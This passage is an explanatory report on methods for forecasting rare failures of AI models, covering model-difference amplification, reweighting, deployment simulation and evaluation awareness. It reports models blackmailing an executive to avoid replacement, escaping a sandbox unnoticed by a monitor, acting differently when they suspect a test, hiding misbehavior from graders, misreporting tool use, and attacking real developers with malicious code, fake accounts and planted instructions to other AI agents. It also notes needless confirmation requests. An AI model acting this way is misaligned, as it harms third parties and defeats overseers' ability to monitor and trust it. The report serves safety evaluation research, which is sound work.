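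The gains were much smaller for events involving three tokens. When the tokens could come in any order, the largest gain after counting the compute used for training was 11-fold, and direct sampling took less compute for the four most common of the five events. These events were also less rare, which explains part of the drop. But allowing any order also gives the event more ways to happen, and a real failure such as deleting data can happen in far more ways.

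GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 has about 2.6 billion, so both models are tiny by current standards. The method generally produced smaller gains and larger errors on Gemma-2, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be due to its bigger vocabulary. Two models are too few to show whether the method gets worse with size, and there is no evidence yet that it works on models like those companies sell.

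### Rare inputs

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reweighted the prompts instead of the answers. It gave small models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be their top choice for the next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton sampled inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then corrected for this with the same kind of weight.

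They compared this with *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Their best version splits the model's internal activity just before the output into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 10,000 real runs yield 100 million artificial ones. Reweighting gave the most accurate estimates, but activation extrapolation did better than direct sampling.

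*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a case in which reweighting must fail. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, so there are no samples to reweight. Yet anyone can estimate the string's probability as one in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

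Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a more practical version, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to write news articles from 2032 that the model finds convincing, and an intelligent model might spot the inconsistencies. Hilton hopes that methods that examine the model's internals could detect the hidden behavior without finding the trigger. In his experiments, though, those methods were less accurate than reweighting, and they examined only the last step before the output.

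### Following a trend between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method by Aranguri and Pernice that Goodfire presented in May 2026, uses the failure rates of models partway between the altered one and the original. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. A *logit* is the score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method blends the scores of the two models:

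blended score = α × original + (1 − α) × altered.

The result is the original model at α = 1 and the altered one at α = 0. Aranguri and Pernice used Qwen 3 4B as the original and a version without its refusal pattern as the altered model. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, as long as the rate was below about 50%. They measured the rate at values of α where failures were common and extended the line to α = 1.

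Suppose the model fails in 50% of runs at α = 0.5 and in 5% at α = 0.7. Increasing α by 0.2 cuts the failure rate tenfold. If that trend continues, the remaining increase of 0.3 cuts the rate by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, which gives a forecast of 0.16% for the original model at α = 1. A straight line through the rates themselves would reach zero near α = 0.72 and turn negative after that.

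The logarithm therefore makes a sensible forecast possible, but it isn't the only reasonable choice. Blending the scores makes the log-odds between any two next tokens change in an exactly straight line. If the log-odds of failing did the same, the forecast would be 0.06% instead of 0.16%. For whole answers, neither the logarithm nor the log-odds of the failure rate has to follow a straight line.

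Small samples add a larger error. If the 5% came from five failures in 100 runs, the exact interval for that rate is 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if the other point had no error, the forecast could range from 0.01% to 1.2%. Measuring at more values of α narrows the range.

Aranguri and Pernice reported that their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than direct sampling. The task was to predict which harmful prompts, among those the model had refused 100 times in a row, would succeed at least once in 100,000 runs. A method can sort prompts well and still be wrong about their rates. Their method also did better than importance sampling, but the version they compared it with sampled only from the fully altered model, without the mixing and switching that keep the weights stable.

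### Both methods on the same failures

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It studies Qwen3-8B after extra training to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords. It fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, because the time the test takes can leak information about the password. The trained model typically doesn't fail in 2,000 runs.

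The researchers make failures common by reversing the change that the training made to the token probabilities, then moving the probabilities further in the same direction. The idea of exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model comes from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), which used it to find rare behaviors but did not estimate their rates.

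They then extrapolate from one strength of alteration instead of several. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm equals the average slope of those answers' log-probabilities across the failures that the altered model produces. The tester can calculate the slope of the log-probability for each observed failure. In the password task, 124 failures among 1,024 runs gave both a failure rate and a slope. Reweighting the same 124 failures gives a second estimate without more runs.

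In 37 of 41 test cases, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. On short pieces of code, where nearly all failures took the same form, reweighting was slightly more accurate when the researchers tuned the strength of alteration for it. The results for whole functions varied much more. The table gives six of the twelve cases, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct count.

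| Failures per 100,000 runs | Failures also found in the altered sample | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 94% | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| 720 | 100% | 1.2 | 0.94 |

The second column shows how many of the original model's failures were programs that the altered model also wrote. Reweighting was accurate when this overlap was nearly complete, but with little or no overlap its estimates could be 77 times too low, or 11 times too high when one rare program happened to appear with a large weight. The direct counts in these rows include only 5 to 37 failures, so errors of less than a factor of two may be noise, but the 77-fold and 11-fold errors are too large to be noise.

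Extrapolation did better with little overlap because it only requires the total failure rate to keep falling along the same line, whichever programs make up the total. But it was sensitive to where the researchers measured that rate. When they moved the measurement one step toward stronger alteration, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. With reweighting, all the estimates stayed within that range after two such steps. After three, the typical error had hardly changed, but one estimate was 283 times too low because the new sample lacked the single answer that had supplied 99% of the earlier estimate.

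Reichherzer and colleagues ran small tests on one model and could check only failures common enough to count directly, but their results match the theory closely. Reweighting assumes nothing about the shape of a curve, but the altered model has to produce every important kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Extrapolation can tolerate some gaps in the sample, but only if the curve stays straight where nobody has measured it.

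### Failures that the altered model doesn't produce

Both methods can give wrong estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose that in the earlier example, a second kind of failure occurs in 0.5% of runs at every value of α. The measured rates become 50.5% and 5.5%, and the line predicts a rate of 0.20% for the original model. The true rate is 0.66%, more than three times as high, because the second kind of failure is a small share of the failures in the altered models but accounts for most of those in the original.

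The third row of the table is a real case in which the model had to write a function that converts a file uploaded by a user. Some file loaders let a malicious file run code, so training had taught the model to use a safe one. The model failed eight times in 100,000 direct runs, always by using the safe loader but not handling an error that the malicious file caused. That fails the benchmark's security test but doesn't show that the file could run code. Only one of the eight failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. Extrapolation underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 8 and reweighting by a factor of 24, so rough agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is right.

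Toxicologists face the same difficulty with chemicals that act differently at high and low doses, as 2-acetylaminofluorene may do in the mouse bladder. In such cases, the tumors at high doses come partly from a process that is absent at low doses, so regulators ask about a chemical's mode of action before they extrapolate. Altering a model is like giving an animal a high dose. Removing the model's refusals reveals how often it might comply with a harmful request, but may reveal nothing about how often it deletes the wrong file by mistake.

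AI testers can calculate how likely each of the altered model's failures would have been in the original model, whereas nobody can calculate how likely a tumor in a high-dose mouse would have been at a low dose. This calculation gives the failure's weight. Failures that happen only because of the alteration get a weight near zero, so they barely affect the reweighted estimate. The failures that cause problems are those that the alteration leaves rare or makes rarer.

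Altering the model in several different ways would help, since a kind of failure that one alteration suppresses may be common under another. Real failures of the original model are also useful, even just a handful from a trial release. The tester can calculate how likely the altered model was to produce each one without further sampling. If one has a weight like answer B's 0.4, 1,000 samples from that altered model are far too few.

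## Predicting failure rates by replaying real conversations

A developer can use altered models to find how often the original would fail on a given set of prompts. To forecast the failure rate in deployment, the developer also needs prompts like those users will send, in roughly the right proportions. A company that has deployed a previous model has millions of such prompts. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called *deployment simulation*, in which it replays past conversations using an unreleased model to generate new responses, then counts the failures.

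*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Because OpenAI released those models, the researchers could compare the forecasts with failure rates in real use.

### How the simulation works

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It cuts each conversation off after the sampled message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has tracked before, and the developer adds any important ones to its list. For each kind of failure on the list, a grader with fixed instructions labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the share it flags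 with the forecast.

An episode here is a single reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, and no user responds to the new model, so the simulation can miss failures that develop over several of the new model's replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If half the flags are false alarms both times, the forecast and the measured rate are both twice the true rate, so the forecast looks accurate.

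The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 categories of failure, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven were harmful or forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

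The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out business accounts, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly. A developer who multiplies these rates by an exposure N should leave the same traffic out of N.

### Which failures will become more common

Developers often mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues predicted this by comparing the new model's simulated rate with a simulated rate for the old one. They compared these predictions with those from one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail. That test covers nine of the forbidden-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

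In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure but omits that it covers only the larger changes. Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

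The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. However, three of the five were about extremism, where none of the models had failed on any difficult prompt, so the difficult-prompt test could only predict no change. The simulation also had little evidence on extremism. Its forecast of 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies corresponds to about two flagged replies among 200,000, and each of its three correct predictions depended on a difference of about one reply. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult-prompt test in seven.

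When the researchers included the categories that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the larger changes. The simulation is probably better than the difficult prompts at predicting these changes, and it doesn't require a new set of prompts for each kind of failure.

### The previous-rate baseline

A developer can also forecast failure rates without simulation, by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts with this *previous-rate baseline*. The table gives eight of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

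| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
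| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate, including the prediction that GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the forecast for fabricated facts, which the model states as true although its own reasoning indicates they aren't, was less accurate than assuming the old rate would stay the same.

The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories. The researchers had *preregistered* their test, meaning that they recorded the predictions, the scoring rule and the statistics before seeing the outcomes. Under that scoring rule, the simulation did slightly worse than the baseline. Their statistical test reverses the sign of the difference between the two methods in every possible combination of categories, and calculates how often the result favors the simulation at least as strongly as the real data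 did. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the claim that simulating is better than assuming no change.

The score measures how improbable the forecast made the real outcome. If the forecast is p and the realized rate is q, and both are small, the penalty per reply compared with a perfect forecast is about

q ln(q/p) − (q − p).

For a given ratio between q and p, this penalty is proportional to q, so common failures dominate the total. Predicting 127.2 fabricated facts instead of 322.3, a 2.5-fold error, added more to the total than predicting calculator hacking 21 times too low. It also added about 40 times as much as the 3.5-fold error on extremism. The test therefore provides little evidence about how accurate the predictions are for the rarest categories.

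Williams and colleagues emphasize that the simulation beat the old-rate baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favors the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in the first group and nearly right in the second. Before release, a developer can't know which group a category will fall into, but can see whether the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those, and the forecast was closer than the old rate in four.

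The correlation between forecast and realized rates is less informative than it looks, because some categories are always about a hundred times as common as others, so almost any reasonable forecast will correlate well. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. The correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous rates are used as the forecast, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

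The researchers registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Later they corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favored the simulation. The p-values against the previous-rate baseline were 0.64 for the first set, 0.20 for the second and 0.66 after the corrections. Against forecasts based on the difficult prompts, they were 0.13, 0.006 and 0.047, in the same order. The first set, the only one made before the release, didn't beat either alternative at the usual 5% level.

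### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do this. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the rate in deployment was 35.2. The previous rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied an 85% drop, but the rate more than tripled.

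Chance can't explain the forecast's error, because at the true rate, 200,000 simulated replies would have contained about 70 cases, and the forecast corresponds to about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, and write that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Calculator hacking is also the main example of the method finding a new kind of failure. OpenAI was not tracking the behavior when it released GPT-5.1, but the automated audit found it when the researchers later simulated that deployment. The result is encouraging, though it covers only one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

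For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misaligned behavior. They assumed the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A failure with a true rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples, so they could rule out new failures at or above that rate. A new failure at half that rate could have gone undetected, even though it would occur about 1,400 times in 100 million replies.

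### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users send the new model different prompts than they sent the old one. To separate these errors, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. This replay has the right model and prompts, so any difference between its failure rate and the rate in real use must come from the environment, apart from chance. The error from the prompts is the difference between this replay's rate and the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations.

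The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the old prompts raise it by 50%, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, which is closer than it would be with either error alone.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Such errors are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in users' prompts, because a developer can improve its own software but can't obtain prompts that users haven't written yet. However, this result comes from only one release. The GPT-5 models succeeded each other within months and did similar things, and a model with major new abilities could change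 what people ask for much more.

Failure rates vary from week to week even with the same model. In the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers sampled from the old model's whole period of use, but now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

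Forecasters can reduce the environment's effect by simulating the old model too, then multiplying its real failure rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. If the environment halves both simulated rates, the ratio is still correct. In the nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, applying this correction with GPT-5.2 as the old model would have lowered the average error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. The correction can't help when the environment suppresses a failure almost completely, because too few cases remain to compare.

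### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has used the method in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, since a pilot in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card in March 2026. The company forecast in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) that 56 in 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. It called the method "still experimental" and warned that some estimates had significant biases. For example, it suspected that a predicted rise in fabricated facts might come from false alarms caused by removing personal details from the conversations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *GPT 5.5* that a company without time to investigate the flaws in its test has to assume the worst case until it has investigated them.

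OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent sixfold improvement since April. But the card's simulations showed no significant change in harassment from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of that improvement must come from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. This is a serious gap, because the main advantage of these forecasts over ordinary test scores is that anyone with the usage data can check them.

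OpenAI repeated the environment check by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. Chance could explain most of the errors for forbidden content, but not several of those for misaligned behavior. These results suggest that the environment has become more realistic. They can't show how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts were, because the check uses neither GPT-5.6 nor its users' prompts.

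### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, to read files, run programs or contact other services. To replay the task faithfully, the developer would have to restore those files, programs and services to their original state. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools by writing a plausible response to each command the agent issues. This second model can look at the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses, and use read-only access to some network services. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

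To test realism, the researchers showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This check is useful, but a simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, which gave rates of misaligned behavior close to those in the real sessions.

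The system cards apply this method to actions that OpenAI rates at severity 3 or higher, meaning a reasonable user would not expect them and would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In April the simulated rate was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In July the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model, though the system card doesn't give the numbers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits deployment simulation with many of the examples of misbehavior that OpenAI disclosed for that model.

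OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or higher, a 53% drop. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 30% to 70%, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A change in what the grader can see is more plausible. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehavior less often than earlier models' did. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's serious failures but only 60% of Astra's, the number of serious failures would have fallen from about 81 to 57, a drop of 30% instead of 53%. Tomek Korbak, who helped develop deployment simulation, said he was "deeply worried" about this trend, according to Transformer. The essay *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What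 Comes Next* argues that some of Astra's apparently better behavior may be a warning sign. The flags alone can't show how much of the drop reflects better behavior. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers, who don't have OpenAI's user data, can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset of chats that users shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error in the predicted failure rates was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's recent data. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly identified which of two models would fail more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

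Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the rates in real use, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of those rates. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, even though none of the original conversations could have contained it. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new kind of failure if they give the model an opportunity for it.

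WildChat offers few opportunities for failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to such work. But those six are among only eight misalignment categories, and the average error across all eight was 3.6-fold. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the gap is unclear. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as outside testers usually have to, raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

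Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had a grader flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misbehavior, such as deception, in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may indicate how prone a model is to serious ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures too. They don't know which explanation is correct, but the second would make the agreement much less useful for forecasting rare, serious failures.

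### Failures too rare to appear in the replay

Replaying more conversations makes the forecast more precise, but the number of runs still limits how low a failure rate can be ruled out, as in ordinary tests. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, the grader gave no run its highest severity rating, which is reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, finding no such failures in 54,218 runs is compatible with a rate of up to one in 18,000.

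OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 100 million replies would contain 500 failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, yet it would occur about ten times in 100 million. The developer would have to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 960 million to estimate its rate to within 20%.

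Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling* as a remedy. The developer divides the conversations into groups, or strata, by how likely a failure seems, and replays more of the risky ones. Each group's failure rate then counts in proportion to the group's share of real traffic:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where w is a group's share of traffic and p its failure rate. This is importance sampling applied to conversations.

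Suppose a filter that uses little compute marks one conversation in 1,000 as risky, perhaps because an agent has a password and has just received an error message. If the new model fails in one in 10,000 risky conversations and never in the others, its overall failure rate is one in ten million. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 1,000 risky ones and would probably show no failures. If the developer instead replays 500,000 risky conversations and 500,000 others, it can expect 50 failures. Dividing 50 by 500,000 and multiplying by 1/1,000 gives one in ten million, with a typical error of about 14%. The filter would have to search 500 million conversations to find that many risky ones, but the new model would have to answer only a million.

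However, the developer doesn't know that the other conversations are safe. Finding no failures in 500,000 of them means their failure rate could still be as high as six in a million, or 60 times the estimated overall rate of one in ten million. At that rate, 100 million conversations could include up to 600 failures in addition to the ten predicted. Stratified sampling can therefore measure a rare failure precisely when the developer knows which conversations are likely to cause it, but it does little to lower the upper bound on failures in the rest. It also can't find failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because no past conversation gives the model a chance to use it.

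## Whether test rates hold in real use

Replayed conversations come from real users, but testers write most safety tests. The failure rate in these tests can be far higher than in real use, because testers choose situations likely to cause failures. It can also be far lower, if the test leaves out something that happens in real use or the model detects the test and behaves differently.

### Provocative tests and missing situations

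Ordinary tasks produce few failures, so testers build scenarios that make failures more likely. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, the model escaped without triggering the monitor in 45% of its attempts.

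That percentage leaves out the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. Both figures measure what the model can do when asked to escape, and neither predicts how often it would escape in ordinary use, where people rarely ask it to.

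Other differences make the test rate too low. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior, so a test in which every tool works will miss some of it. Users also react to what the model does, for example by rewording a request it refused, while many tests stop after one answer.

People also share jailbreaks that work. If a jailbreak makes up one in a million prompts at release and one in 10,000 a month later, it will cause 100 times as many failures a day, even though the model hasn't changed. The failure rate can also fall after release, as users give up on tasks the model handles badly and the developer blocks known jailbreaks.

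### How often models recognize a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test rate will underestimate how often it behaves unsafely in deployment.

Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete episode and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Finally, they searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the answer.

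| Episodes | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (public mathematics test) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

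The real and replayed samples each contained at least 224,000 episodes, and the test samples ranged from 360 to about 10,000. Across all six kinds of test, including two private ones not in the table, the detector labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests.

These percentages show that a model can find the clues if it looks for them, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed them while it was working. In the tests for scheming, the detector recognized nearly every run as a test, but GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only about a quarter of them. In the rest, it may not have noticed, or may have noticed without writing it down. The detector relied mostly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

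The detector's mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. These mistakes would give users little protection. A model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested would pass nearly every test, but it would behave well in only about one real conversation in 20 and fail at its usual rate in the other 19.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious clues that a model is being tested, though its forecasts may have other errors. But newer models raise the possibility of a test far more often in written scenarios. In the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

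Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, and the figure comes from one set of tests. Still, it greatly weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If a model raised the possibility in 96% of 3,000 episodes, only 120 would show how it behaves when it doesn't raise it. With no failures in those 120, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1% for all 3,000. Even the higher bound assumes that the 120 episodes otherwise resemble real use.

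### Whether awareness changes behavior

A model can recognize every test and still behave the same way in use. Let a be the share of test episodes in which the model suspects a test, and b the share of real episodes in which it does. If the model fails at rate s when it suspects a test and at rate u when it doesn't, then

test rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

rate in use = b × s + (1 − b) × u.

If s equals u, the two rates are the same whatever a and b are. A developer therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how much s and u differ.

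*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4 as an email assistant in an invented company, where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a model that suspected a test in 96% of test runs and 5% of real episodes would blackmail the executive in about 8% of the test runs and 53% of the real episodes.

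The experiment doesn't establish that suspicion affected whether the model resorted to blackmail. The model reached its own conclusion about whether the scenario was real, and whatever led it to that conclusion may also have made blackmail more likely. To test whether suspicion has an effect, researchers would have to vary the model's level of suspicion themselves.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code only when it believed it was in a test. When they steered its internal activity away from signs of a test, it wrote code as it would in real use, even if the prompt contained clues that it was in a test. This is good evidence that steering can work. However, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the behavior, whereas a developer looking for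 unknown failures wouldn't know it.

According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has studied the effect of suppressing such signals in one of its Mythos models. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity, found that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. The objection is fair, because "shaped a choice" could mean that the model became safer, more reckless or more verbose. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

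A test with no failures could mislead even if the model doesn't know it is being tested. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* warns that if a model can act at very low rates of its own choosing, we couldn't infer from such a test how it will behave in deployment.

### The July 2026 incident

A model can also conclude that a real situation is a simulation. In July 2026, AISI was running a hacking challenge in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but some attacked real targets instead. AISI counted unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten of 122 runs across several models, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

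In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 36%. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. Every run used the same challenge, so 21% is close to an elicitation probability for one prompt and can't be multiplied by the volume of ordinary traffic to estimate how often such actions would occur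 in deployment.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If that belief caused the attack, the model might have stopped once it knew the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They tried nine amounts of added information, from none to all 16 pieces, and ran the task 25 times with each. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer directly.

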